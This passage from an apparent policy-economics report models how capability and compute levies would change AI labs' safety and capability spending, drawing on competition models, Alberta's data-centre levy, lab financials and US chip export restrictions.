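The letters have new meanings here. Now *k* sets how quickly either kind of work becomes more expensive as a lab does more of it, rather than how safety scales, and *s* no longer means the odds of safety. The capability levy is *t*. A new letter, δ (delta), measures crowding-out, which is how much costlier safety work becomes when the same lab does more capability work, because both need the same scarce staff and chips.

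The labs first choose *x* and *s* and then compete for customers. Let *V* stand for 1 + *x* + *s*, the value of a lab's service. Under quantity competition, a lab's best response is to sell half of *V* − γ · (rival's *q*). Solving for both labs together gives

*q* = [2*V* − γ · (rival's *V*)] / (4 − γ²).

The price turns out to equal *q*, so the lab's revenue is *q*². If *V* rises by a small amount, *q* rises by 2/(4 − γ²) times that amount, and revenue by 4*q*/(4 − γ²) times. Since identical labs each sell *V*/(2 + γ), the gain from a little more capability or safety work is *mV* per unit, where

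*m* = 4 / [(4 − γ²)(2 + γ)] under quantity competition.

Under price competition, each lab's best price is

*p* = [(2 − γ²)*V* − γ · (rival's *V*)] / (4 − γ²),

and its revenue is *p*²/(1 − γ²). The same steps lead to

*m* = 2(2 − γ²) / [(4 − γ²)(1 + γ)(2 − γ)] under price competition.

A lab adds safety work until the gain from a little more equals its cost:

*m*(1 + *x* + *s*) = *ks* + δ*x*.

Solving for *s* gives

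*s* = [*m* + (*m* − δ)*x*] / (*k* − *m*).

The levy *t* doesn't appear in this equation, so it can change safety work only by changing capability work, *x*. If both labs do one unit less capability work, each has a weaker service to sell, which lowers the gain from safety work by *m*. The cut also frees staff and chips, which lowers the cost of safety work by δ. Because the levy reduces *x*, it increases safety work only if δ is greater than *m*.

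| Similarity of the services, γ | Threshold for δ, quantity competition | Threshold for δ, price competition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Approaching 1 (identical) | 0.44 | 0.33 |

At γ = 0.8, a capability levy reduces safety work under both kinds of competition if δ is below about 0.37 and increases it under both if δ is above about 0.43. Between those values, the direction of the effect depends on whether developers compete in quantities or prices.

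The next table shows how much a levy of 0.1 changes each kind of work when *k* = 3 and γ = 0.8. That levy is roughly a fifth of what the last unit of capability work costs a lab.

| Crowding-out, δ | Safety work, quantity competition | Safety work, price competition | Capability work, quantity competition | Capability work, price competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.9% | −1.7% | −22% | −25% |
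| 0.4 | −0.2% | +0.3% | −23% | −27% |
| 0.6 | +1.7% | +2.5% | −25% | −29% |
| 2.0 | +37% | +43% | −61% | −70% |

The kind of competition changes whether safety work rises or falls only at δ = 0.4, and there the change is too small for any official to detect. The amount of crowding-out matters far more than the kind of competition. Capability work falls by over a fifth in every row, so the AI models would be safer even where safety work fell slightly, unless stronger models are hardly any harder to make safe.

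A compute levy is worse for safety spending. If the labs paid 0.1 on each unit of both safety and capability work, then at δ = 0.4 both would fall by 24 percent under quantity competition and 27 percent under price competition. No amount of crowding-out reverses this in the example, because the levy gives a lab no reason to prefer safety work to capability work.

The choice of *k* matters because the equilibrium must be stable, meaning that labs return to it after a small disturbance. If investing is too cheap, a lab with a small lead under price competition keeps investing more while its rival gives up. With γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.4, *k* has to exceed about 2.5 to prevent this. The minimum is higher when services are nearly identical, about 4.75 at γ = 0.9. When improvements are cheap and services almost interchangeable, the more likely result is one dominant lab, and the thresholds above would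 no longer apply.

### Where crowding-out is likely to lie

If a lab's capability and safety teams shared nothing, δ would be zero. If they drew on one common pool, so that an hour of capability work raised the cost of safety work by as much as another hour of safety work would, δ would equal *k*. The threshold of 0.43 is about a seventh of the way from fully separate to fully shared, and 0.37 is about an eighth. With these numbers, modest sharing is enough for a capability levy to increase safety work.

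Anthropic's description of its compute as one shared resource suggests much more sharing than that, at least in the short run. Over several years the lab can buy more chips and hire more people, which lowers δ. A levy might therefore increase safety work at first and have less effect later, as in the earlier contest example where contracts fixed each lab's stock of chips. But *k* = 3 is an assumption, and no lab has published the figures needed to estimate δ.

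The example also assumes that customers value safety work as much as capability work. They have some reason to value safety, because a company that deploys a model is responsible for the model's mistakes, as Observer points out. If customers would pay only half as much for safety as for capability, the threshold for δ would also halve, to about 0.21 or 0.19, because the reward for safety would be smaller and a weaker service would reduce it by less. The threshold would be higher if customers demanded more safety from more capable models, which seems likely for agents that spend money or change a company's software.

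The number of labs affects the threshold at least as much as the kind of competition does. Under quantity competition with γ = 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.43 with two labs to 0.36 with three and 0.31 with four. With more labs, each has a smaller share of the market, so it loses fewer sales if its service is weaker.

### Published comparisons of investment

*Comparing Cournot and Bertrand Equilibria in a Differentiated Duopoly with Product R&D*, by Symeonidis, is the closest published analogue. It models two firms that spend on research to improve their products and then compete in quantities or prices. Research spending and prices are both higher under quantity competition. These results also hold with a second form of demand and with a second way for research to spill over between firms.

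The illustration above gives the same ranking because of how rivals react. When a lab improves its service under quantity competition, its rival sells less, which helps the lab, but under price competition the rival cuts its price, which hurts the lab. At γ = 0.8, these reactions raise the reward for an improvement by 19 percent under quantity competition and lower it by 19 percent under price competition.

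The ranking reverses if labs ignore these reactions. *A differential game analysis of R&D in oligopoly with differentiated goods* (2019) models firms that invest in lowering their costs and fix their whole research plan at the start. At any given level of cost, they invest more under price competition, where they also sell more. If the labs in the illustration chose prices or quantities at the same time as their research, without expecting rivals to react to that research, the threshold would be 0.46 under price competition and 0.36 under quantity competition. The range between these thresholds, where the kind of competition matters, is wider than when labs account for reactions. Within it, a capability levy increases safety work only under quantity competition.

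Labs that announce their models months before setting prices probably expect a reaction, but labs that keep their research secret until launch may not. Either way, the threshold stays between about 0.36 and 0.46 for two labs with similar services, a small range compared with the uncertainty about δ.

Häckner (2000), in *A Note on Price and Quantity Competition in Differentiated Oligopolies*, showed that some results for two firms don't hold for three or more. For example, when products are substitutes, high-quality firms may earn more under price competition than under quantity competition. A lab with a clear lead might then have more money for research under price competition than the two-lab example implies.

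### How a levy reaches prices and rivals

A capability levy doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it gives a lab no direct reason to raise its prices. In the example with δ = 0.4, the levy lowers prices by 2.9 percent under both kinds of competition, because customers pay less for a service that has improved less.

A compute levy does raise the cost of serving customers. If both labs owe the same small charge on each unit they sell, the price rises by

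(1 + γ)/(2 + γ) of the charge under quantity competition, and

1/(2 − γ) of the charge under price competition.

With γ = 0.8 and the labs' research held fixed, customers pay 64 percent of the charge when labs compete in quantities and 83 percent when they compete in prices. Under price competition, labs with more similar services have less profit from which to absorb a charge, so they pass more of it on to customers, and almost all of it when the services are nearly identical.

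Actual prices may respond more slowly. By April 2026 the hourly rent for one of Nvidia's most advanced chips had risen 48 percent in two months, to $4.08, yet labs were rationing use instead of raising their own prices as much. This is only a rough guide to how a levy would affect prices, because labs get most of their chips through long contracts and pay the market rent only on the rest. A lab that already sells all it can produce has little to gain from changing its price when its costs rise, so at first a levy would mostly reduce its profit.

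The two kinds of competition differ more when only one lab pays, as might happen if a state taxed electricity and only one lab had data centres there. The taxed lab sells less, and some of its customers move to the rival. For each unit of sales the taxed lab loses, the rival gains γ/2 under quantity competition and γ/(2 − γ²) under price competition. At γ = 0.8, the rival gains 40 percent of the lost sales under quantity competition and about 59 percent under price competition, and the same charge reduces the taxed lab's sales by nearly twice as much under price competition.

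In this model, each lab's reward for safety work is proportional to its sales. Suppose neither lab has invested yet, and one of them owes a charge of 0.05 per unit. Under quantity competition, its reward for safety work falls by 8 percent and its rival's rises by 3 percent. Under price competition, its reward falls by 12 percent and its rival's rises by 7 percent. The charge therefore shifts safety work from the charged lab to its rival and reduces the total incentive for it.

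These figures assume that the rival can serve the customers who leave the taxed lab. If its chips are already fully in use, those customers have to wait for new capacity, use less AI or settle for a weaker model. While compute is scarce, the diversion is likely to be smaller than either figure. It would grow towards 40 percent as labs added capacity, and towards 59 percent if they ended up with spare chips.

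### Why a contest can give a different answer

In the earlier contest between identical labs, a 100 percent capability levy reduced safety compute by 13 percent in the main example. In this model, a capability levy instead increases safety work once crowding-out exceeds the threshold. The two models make different assumptions about how safety affects a lab.

In the contest, safety spending only prevents disasters, so labs with weaker models need less of it. In the product market, a lab spends on safety because customers pay for it. Customers still pay for it when models are weaker, but the lab sells less and so earns a little less from safety.

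The contest model also has no crowding-out. Each lab buys compute at a fixed price, so doing less capability work doesn't make safety work cheaper. In the product model, cheaper safety work is the only reason a capability levy can increase safety spending. Adding crowding-out to the contest model would bring the two models' results closer together.

The contest's prize also keeps its value when a tax weakens every lab. In the product market, customers buy less when every lab's service is weaker, so a tax on all labs reduces the revenue they earn from both capability and safety work.

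Research on ordinary industries contains a similar disagreement. Symeonidis distinguishes models like his, in which one firm can succeed without stopping others, from patent races, in which one firm's success prevents another's. He cites a 1990 study by Delbono and Denicolò that found more research under price competition in a patent race for identical products, the opposite of his result. If being first to automate AI research works like winning a patent, fierce price competition could make labs race harder even as it reduces what they earn from gradual improvements.

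Frontier labs compete in both ways at once. Anthropic sells a service whose quality customers can compare from month to month, and Mowshowitz attributes its slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors' models. Anthropic also treats automating its own research as a race it must not lose. The two models of competition may therefore apply to different parts of the same safety budget.

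Customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data, insult their clients or follow instructions hidden in a web page. They have much less reason to pay for research that makes a global catastrophe slightly less likely, since almost all the benefit goes to other people. A capability levy could therefore increase the safety work that customers notice while labs spend less on preventing catastrophe. An official who saw only total safety spending might wrongly conclude that the levy had made labs more careful about catastrophic risk, which it was meant to reduce.

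## Allowing for labs with different costs

Labs differ in how they get their chips, how much profit they have to cover a levy, and how much they earn from an hour of compute. A single-rate levy can therefore cost one lab much more than another, and the risk of disaster may depend on which lab gains an advantage.

### Owners and renters

Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, designs its own AI chips and expects to spend $195 to $205 billion on capital investment in 2026 (TheWrap, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026). Anthropic, which rents nearly all its compute, invested only $482 million in the first half of the year (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). By the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). The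 distinction between owning and renting is becoming less sharp, because Anthropic has begun to buy some chips and install them in buildings that other companies run.

How a levy affects chip owners and renters depends on the tax base. A tax on new chips doesn't apply to chips a company already has. If the tax leads companies to install fewer new chips, rents rise for old chips too, which benefits their owners and raises renters' costs.

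A tax on data-centre receipts also favours companies that own their data centres, even if it assigns a minimum taxable value to the compute they use themselves. Google Cloud earned $11.12 billion of operating income on $30.71 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If renting out chips is about as profitable as the rest of that business, compute that rents for $100 costs Google about $64. If the minimum is cost plus 10 percent, Google would be taxed on about $70 when it uses that compute itself. At a rate of 3 percent, the tax would be $3 on the compute if rented out and $2.11 if used in-house.

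Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). When one of them passes a tax on to Anthropic, it recovers its own cost and raises a competitor's costs.

### Profits and losses

The three companies' results for the third quarter of 2026 were very different. The Alphabet figures come from Xinhua and the others from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

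| | Alphabet | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6 billion | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | +$40.6 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Main source of compute | Own data centres | Rented | Rented |

A compute levy takes a larger share of revenue from a lab that earns less revenue per dollar of compute. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Tully. A 10 percent levy would have taken 4.8 percent of that revenue, but more than half of the quarter's operating profit. OpenAI expects to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 and to earn $840 billion in revenue, according to *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* in Tom's Hardware. The same levy would take about 10 percent of that projected revenue. If OpenAI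 still bought all that compute, its projected cash shortfall would grow from $278 billion to about $364 billion.

Losses alone don't make a lab respond more strongly to a levy. A lab that could always raise money would weigh the price of another hour of compute against the value of that hour, regardless of past losses. A lab that can't raise any more from investors has to cut something, and safety research is an obvious candidate because it brings in no revenue. According to OpenAI's own financial model, the $122 billion it raised in March could run out in 2028. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that even Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than it generated in the third quarter and issued $28.7 billion of debt. Alphabet, however, can borrow against a very profitable advertising business.

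Being ahead in AI is also different from being profitable. Anthropic had higher sales than OpenAI in the third quarter, but both made operating losses. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from search and other services that predate the AI race.

### Alberta's credit

Alberta's levy on data-centre hardware can burden some companies and spare others because it covers only data centres with at least 75 megawatts of electrical capacity. The top yearly rate is 2 percent, and it applies to only part of the equipment's cost. Mondaq's *Powering The Cloud*, a legal analysis of the law, gives an example in which equipment that cost $10,000 incurs a levy of $90 in each of its first three years and $30 a year after that. The total over five years is $330, or 3.3 percent of the cost.

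The credit against corporate tax equals the levy paid. An operator can carry unused credit forward for seven years, but the province never pays it out in cash. The next table compares two operators that each install $10 billion of equipment. One has a taxable profit of $2 billion a year in Alberta, where the corporate tax rate is 8 percent, and the other makes a loss. Amounts are in millions of Canadian dollars and ignore the delay before the levy is due.

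| First year | Profitable operator | Loss-making operator |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax before the credit | 160 | 0 |
| Levy | 90 | 90 |
| Credit used | −90 | 0 |
| Total paid | 160 | 90 |
| Increase caused by the levy | 0 | 90 |

An operator needs a taxable profit of about $1.1 billion a year, or 11 percent of what its equipment cost, to use the whole credit at once. If the loss-making operator has to wait seven years to become profitable and use its first credit, it loses 42 percent of the credit's value at a discount rate of 8 percent a year. If it takes longer than that, it loses the whole credit. An earlier analysis on Mondaq also describes the levy as a real cost for companies without enough profit and as neutral for the rest.

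The profit has to be taxable in Alberta, so a company as profitable as Alphabet would pay the levy in full if it reported no profit there. *Alberta minister defends data centre levy as opposition raises cost concerns* (Palliser Post, 2026) reports that technology minister Nate Glubish defended the levy in November 2026 as a way to reach foreign companies that move their profits elsewhere. Canada also lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment quickly, so even a successful data centre may show tax losses for years.

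The levy can also affect how a start-up gets its compute. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (2025) imposes the levy on whoever lawfully possesses the equipment, including leased equipment. A loss-making lab that leased chips and ran them itself would owe the levy but could not use the credit immediately. If the lab bought cloud services instead, the cloud company would owe the levy. A cloud company with enough taxable profit in Alberta could offset the levy with the credit, so it would have no extra cost to pass on. The credit therefore gives start-ups a reason to depend on larger companies, some of which compete with them.

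Alberta designed the levy to raise revenue, and its effect on AI safety is probably tiny. But a larger levy with the same credit would in practice tax each lab at a different rate, depending on where the lab reports its profits rather than on how dangerous its models are.

### A very large advantage for one lab

Jensen and colleagues used their model to study labs that pay different prices for compute. They describe the lower price as a subsidy, but an exemption from a levy has the same effect. If a 100 percent levy doubles the price for everyone else, the exempt lab pays half as much as its rivals.

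They found that a government can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving one lab a large enough advantage. Rivals then have almost no chance of winning, so the favoured lab gains little from further capability work and can put its cheap compute into safety.

A small cost advantage may instead raise the risk of disaster. In the earlier two-lab example with a strong safety-performance tradeoff (θ = 1.5), the risk is 10.9 percent when both labs pay the same price. If one lab's price falls to 37 percent of its rival's, the risk rises to 11.1 percent, because the favoured lab builds a stronger model and the race is still close. The risk falls to 10.7 percent when the favoured lab pays 12 percent of its rival's price, and to 9.3 percent when it pays 2.5 percent.

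Exempting one lab from a realistic levy could not create an advantage that large. When θ is 1, the risk in the example depends only on the ratio of the two prices. To lower the risk from 16.7 to 13.5 percent by exempting one lab, a government would have to charge the other a levy of about 2,100 percent, and lowering it to 9.7 percent would take about 15,000 percent.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

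- **The prize has a fixed size.** Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not strictly hold if labs valued performance for its own sake, for example because they wanted advanced AI sooner. The favoured lab would then keep using cheap compute to build stronger models after its rivals had fallen behind. Labs that sell their models do earn more from better ones, so this is a serious limitation.
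- **Every lab loses something in a disaster.** Without that loss, a lab with no hope of winning has little reason to be careful. In the θ = 1 example, it would still have an 18 percent chance of causing a disaster, however far ahead the favoured lab was.
- **Labs cannot leave the race.** A huge advantage for one lab is exactly the situation in which the others would leave.

### Favouring the more productive lab

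If the government can offer only a moderate advantage, it has to decide which lab should get it. Jensen and colleagues considered two labs, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same capability compute. The table applies their model to the earlier example, assuming the labs' risks are independent. It shows the chance of disaster under a 100 percent compute levy with different exemptions.

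| Safety-performance tradeoff, θ | No levy | Both labs pay | More productive lab exempt | Less productive lab exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.9% | 50.9% | 46.8% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 31.4% | 29.2% | 30.7% |
| 1.0 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| 1.5 | 12.8% | 12.0% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| 2.0 | 9.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

When θ is zero, exempting the less productive lab is slightly safer than exempting the more productive one. When θ is 0.5 or higher, exempting the more productive lab is safer. At θ = 2, exempting the more productive lab is no longer safer than charging both. Jensen and colleagues found the same pattern, including a range of high θ in which favouring neither lab was safest.

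They attribute this to the pressure on each lab. When stronger models are no harder to make safe, both labs are willing to invest in safety. A wider gap between them then mainly hurts the weaker lab, which cuts corners on safety to keep up. When stronger models are much harder to make safe, both labs are reluctant to invest in safety, and a wider gap eases the pressure on the leader. Helping the weaker lab achieves less in this case, because it still has to cut corners to compete.

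The θ = 1 row shows the second case. When both labs pay the tax, the more productive lab has odds of 8.2 to 1 against causing a disaster, worse than its rival's 10.3 to 1, because it builds the stronger model. Exempting the more productive lab improves its odds to 8.9 to 1 and slightly improves its rival's. Exempting the rival instead makes the race closer and lowers the more productive lab's odds to 7.7 to 1.

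The answer changes if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Favouring the more productive lab is then safer whenever θ is above −1, that is, unless better performance makes a model much easier to keep safe. This is because a careless lab that is unlikely to win adds little to the risk. Officials would therefore need to know whether the losing labs' models are also dangerous, since those models might escape or reach people who would misuse them.

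In the example, the choice of tax base affects the risk more than these exemptions do. With θ = 1, a 100 percent capability levy on both labs lowers the risk from 18.8 to 16.2 percent, while the best exemption from a compute levy lowers it only to 17.9 percent. An exemption worth 3.3 percent, about the size of Alberta's credit, would change the risk by roughly 0.04 percentage points.

### Favouring the more cautious lab

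Charging a careful lab less for compute seems natural. Jensen and colleagues tested this with two labs, one that correctly judges how much safety it gets from its compute and one that is too optimistic. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the second lab is extremely optimistic, favouring the careful lab is always safer, because a lab that thinks safety is trivial will spend very little on it even with cheap compute.

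If the two labs disagree only a little, favouring the more optimistic one can be safer. If either lab can cause a disaster, favouring the cautious lab isn't necessarily better, even when their disagreement is extreme.

The researchers also tried a different definition of caution, in which the cautious lab expects to lose more from a disaster than the other lab does. In the θ = 1 example, suppose the labs are equally productive but the cautious lab would lose twice as much. The risk is 14.7 percent if both pay a 100 percent compute levy. Exempting the cautious lab raises the risk to 14.8 percent, and exempting the other lab instead lowers it to 14.2 percent.

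These differences are small, but they illustrate how the less cautious lab responds more to competition. When the exemption gives the cautious lab cheaper compute, the less cautious lab cuts back on safety to keep up, and its odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 10.7 to 10.4. The cautious lab's odds rise from 14.0 to 14.3, which isn't enough to offset that fall. If the less cautious lab gets the exemption instead, it has less reason to hurry, and its odds rise to 11.3. The cautious lab doesn't cut back on safety in response, and its odds also rise slightly.

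When safety and performance trade off more strongly, favouring the lab that fears disaster more can be better, especially if safety work is very productive or compute is expensive. All these results assume that labs value safety only because a disaster would deprive them of the prize or cause them a loss. A lab that cared about safety for its own sake might use an exemption quite differently.

### One rate, a threshold or a rate for each lab

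A single rate is the simplest for officials to set, because they don't have to judge which lab is more productive or more cautious. They still have to choose between a percentage and a fixed charge. If one lab pays $2 for an hour on a chip and another pays $3, a 10 percent levy leaves the first lab's price at 67 percent of the second's. A fixed charge of 25 cents an hour raises it to 69 percent, which narrows the gap between the labs. By the reasoning above, a narrower gap is more likely to increase the risk when θ is high.

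A threshold exempts small operators, usually to protect new companies. In the model, this resembles exempting the less productive lab. When θ is 1 or higher, that exemption is more dangerous than taxing both labs. Protecting start-ups may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as lower prices, but it shouldn't automatically count as a safety measure.

Thresholds can also fail to exempt small users. Alberta's applies to the capacity of a whole site, so a company that uses 10 megawatts in a shared 100-megawatt facility owes the levy, as Mondaq's *Powering The Cloud* explains. The amount owed also jumps at the threshold. If a site with $2 billion of new equipment grew from 74 to 75 megawatts, its operator would owe $18 million a year on the equipment it already had. Exempting the first part of every lab's compute would avoid the jump, and large labs would still pay the full rate on each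 additional unit.

In theory, setting a separate rate for each lab could do better than either of these, but only if the government knew a great deal. Jensen and colleagues assume that it can observe each lab's productivity and beliefs about safety. They leave for later work how much would be lost if labs could hide their true preferences. Labs would have good reason to hide them. If caution earned a discount, every lab would claim to be cautious, and if officials instead favoured the less cautious lab, as in the example above, labs would gain by appearing reckless.

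Even a perfectly informed government would need the right value of θ. If an official exempted the less productive lab in the belief that θ was zero, and θ was actually 1.5, the risk would rise from 12.0 to 12.8 percent.

Lobbying is the second objection. A 10 percent levy on Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 would have cost almost $1.8 billion a year, so an exemption would justify a large lobbying budget. In Alberta, special cases accumulated quickly even under a much smaller levy. Soon after the province announced it, industry executives warned that the levy could slow investment, according to The Logic (2025). The law then gave lower rates to sites that supplied their own power, and the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Fiscal Measures Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (2026) proposed changing the formula again and backdating the change to January. In November the government exempted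 equipment used only for cryptocurrency mining, also backdated to January, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta excludes qualifying cryptocurrency mining equipment from data centre levy calculations* (2026). This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, but an opposition member has asked the government for assurances that data-centre deals don't favour insiders.

Alberta's minister may sign an agreement of up to 25 years with an individual operator, but the total levy can't be lower than it would be under the ordinary formula at the time of signing. Because the law compares totals without adjusting for when payments are made, an operator can still gain by paying later. The agreement also protects the operator if the province raises its rates.

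The last objection is that favouring one lab concentrates power. A government that relied on one lab having a very large advantage would deliberately leave that lab without serious competitors. In Jensen and colleagues' model, that outcome counts as a success if no disaster occurs, because the model leaves out any harm the lab might do with its position. The lab could charge customers more and would become harder to regulate. If officials had misjudged how careful it was, no other lab would be close enough to replace it.

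## Allowing for rivals outside the levy

A lab can escape a levy by being based abroad, being too small to owe anything, or moving its computing somewhere untaxed. Taxed labs then compete with untaxed ones, so the levy's effect on risk depends partly on how the untaxed labs respond.

### When one lab slows down alone

Gan calculates what happens if one of three racing labs slows to the coordinated pace while the other two choose freely. The restrained lab puts 0.06 percent of its compute into capability research, but its rivals cut their share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule binding all three labs would lower it to 6 percent, so one lab's restraint achieves 27 percent of that reduction.

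| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When a lab drops back, its rivals become more likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. This gives them a reason to speed up, because in a closer two-way contest a head start shifts the odds more. It also gives them a reason to slow down, because they already expect to win more often and so have more to lose from a catastrophe. For a small amount of restraint, Gan shows that rivals slow down if

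prize / ordinary value of a lab > *N*(*N* − 2),

where *N* is the number of labs, and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. It is 3 with three labs and 8 with four. Gan's baseline prize is exactly three times a lab's ordinary value, so slight restraint by one of three labs leaves the others' pace unchanged.

Drastic restraint is more likely to slow rivals. If one of three labs practically leaves the race, Gan's formula implies that the other two slow whenever the prize exceeds one lab's ordinary value. In the baseline, they then require a hazard reduction of at least about 7.5 percent to accept a month's delay, down from 8.3 percent.

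A levy on one lab would differ from this experiment. Gan sets the restrained lab's research share directly, and only an enormous levy would push a lab to 0.06 percent, so the lower rows of the table are more realistic. The model also leaves out customers and the chip market. Some of the taxed lab's customers would move to its rivals, which could also buy the chips it no longer wanted, and both would help the rivals speed up. But Gan fixes safety at 5 percent of compute, while a capability levy might lead the taxed lab to choose a larger share.

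The earlier contest between two labs allows for that choice. The next table shows the effect of a 100 percent capability levy on one or both labs, with θ = 1. In the last column, the domestic lab would lose twice as much in a disaster as its foreign rival, so the rival is less careful.

| Who pays | Chance of disaster, identical labs | Chance of disaster, less careful foreign lab |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.7% | 14.7% |
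| Domestic lab only | 15.3% | 13.6% |
| Both | 14.2% | 12.6% |

Taxing only the domestic lab achieves slightly more than half the reduction in both columns. When the labs are identical, the taxed lab cuts capability compute by 41 percent and safety compute by 17 percent. Its rival cuts capability compute by 3 percent and raises safety compute by 3 percent, because it is now more likely to win and has more to protect.

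A compute levy on one lab lowers the risk much less, from 16.7 to 16.5 percent when the labs are identical. In the earlier example of unequally productive labs, taxing only one lab raised the risk, whichever lab paid, when the safety-performance tradeoff was weaker (θ = 0.5).

### Helping less careful foreign labs

Critics of a domestic levy can argue that it helps less careful foreign labs. Anthropic, which would have to pay such a levy, argues that democracies must lead in AI and that Chinese labs are not far behind in model quality. If those labs are also less careful, slowing American labs could make the world more dangerous even if every American model became safer.

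The contest example supports part of this argument. When only the domestic lab pays, the less careful lab's chance of winning rises from 54 to 59 percent. The risk of disaster still falls, but someone who cares mainly about which country wins could reasonably reject the levy.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that domestic rules can also raise the risk of catastrophe. In the paper's scenario, a foreign follower starts six months behind the leading country, races at full speed and learns about safety half as fast. If the leading country races too, the global chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. The table shows how that chance changes under rules that apply only to the leading country.

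| Domestic rule | Global chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97% |
| Researchers may use only older AI models | 87% |
| 2.5% of compute for capability research, 5% for safety | 57% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% |

The first two rules would make the leading country's AI safer if it had no rival. But they slow development mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which lets the follower draw close just then. Fixed research shares spread the delay over the whole period. The last rule does best largely because it requires more safety research. The same timing problem could make a levy whose rate rose steeply with capability riskier than a flat one when a foreign rival is close behind.

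These figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final level of capability. If the follower remains dangerous until it reaches that level too, the risk is 99 percent with no rule and 86 percent under the last rule.

One reply to the critics is that slowing the leader also slows the follower. In Gan's baseline, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to close a six-month gap, because there would be less and less left to copy. This gives a government only a little room to act alone. If the leading country cut research to 0.06 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months.

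Foreign labs may also benefit from safety research done under a levy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even research by one country could make every country's practices safer. In one of Gan's scenarios, where both countries carry on to the final level, the risk falls from 90 to 35 percent if the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A levy would have this effect only if labs did useful safety research and published it.

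*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) rejects the idea that restraint is a concession to adversaries, because its purpose is to benefit the United States. That answers the objection, but whether the United States would benefit still depends on how its rivals respond. The critics' premise is also uncertain, because Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast and doesn't estimate the rate from any country's labs.

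### What chip restrictions did to Chinese labs

The American restrictions on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022, are the nearest real test of making compute more expensive for only some competitors. For several years, Chinese labs avoided much of their effect. Traders smuggled in banned chips, and labs rented others in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

Compute was sometimes even cheaper in China. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* cites a Financial Times report that small Chinese companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight restricted chips, compared with about $10 in the United States. Larger companies that avoided smuggled chips listed prices two to four times as high as those of the small companies.

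Server prices in China rose sharply after the authorities cracked down on smuggling. In April 2026, a server with Nvidia's advanced B300 chips cost about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States, according to The Next Web (2026). Tom's Hardware later reported a Chinese price above $1.1 million and a US price of nearly $400,000. For a buyer of a new server, these gaps are equivalent to a tax of 80 to 175 percent. Rents in China rose less, to American levels or somewhat higher.

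The restrictions don't explain the whole rise in Chinese prices, because chips became scarce everywhere. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the rent for an older Nvidia chip on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. The difference between Chinese and American prices is therefore a better measure of the restrictions' effect than the rise in Chinese prices alone.

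The United States has also taxed some chips bound for China. Since January 2026 it has charged a 25 percent tariff on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips that pass through the country on their way to foreign buyers. Jacobs explains in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* that chips for American data centres are exempt. The tariff isn't a good test of a tax on rivals' compute, because both governments also limited the number of chips. Washington capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, and Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips.

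About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending in October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Nobody can separate the tariff's effect from the effects of these limits on shipments.

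Labs responded to scarce compute by using it more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the export rules. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only seven months on average since 2023.

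A levy with a size threshold that exempted labs with a tenth of a leader's compute could exempt labs whose models are less than a year behind. Officials would also have to lower the threshold over time, as labs learned to do more with the same chips.

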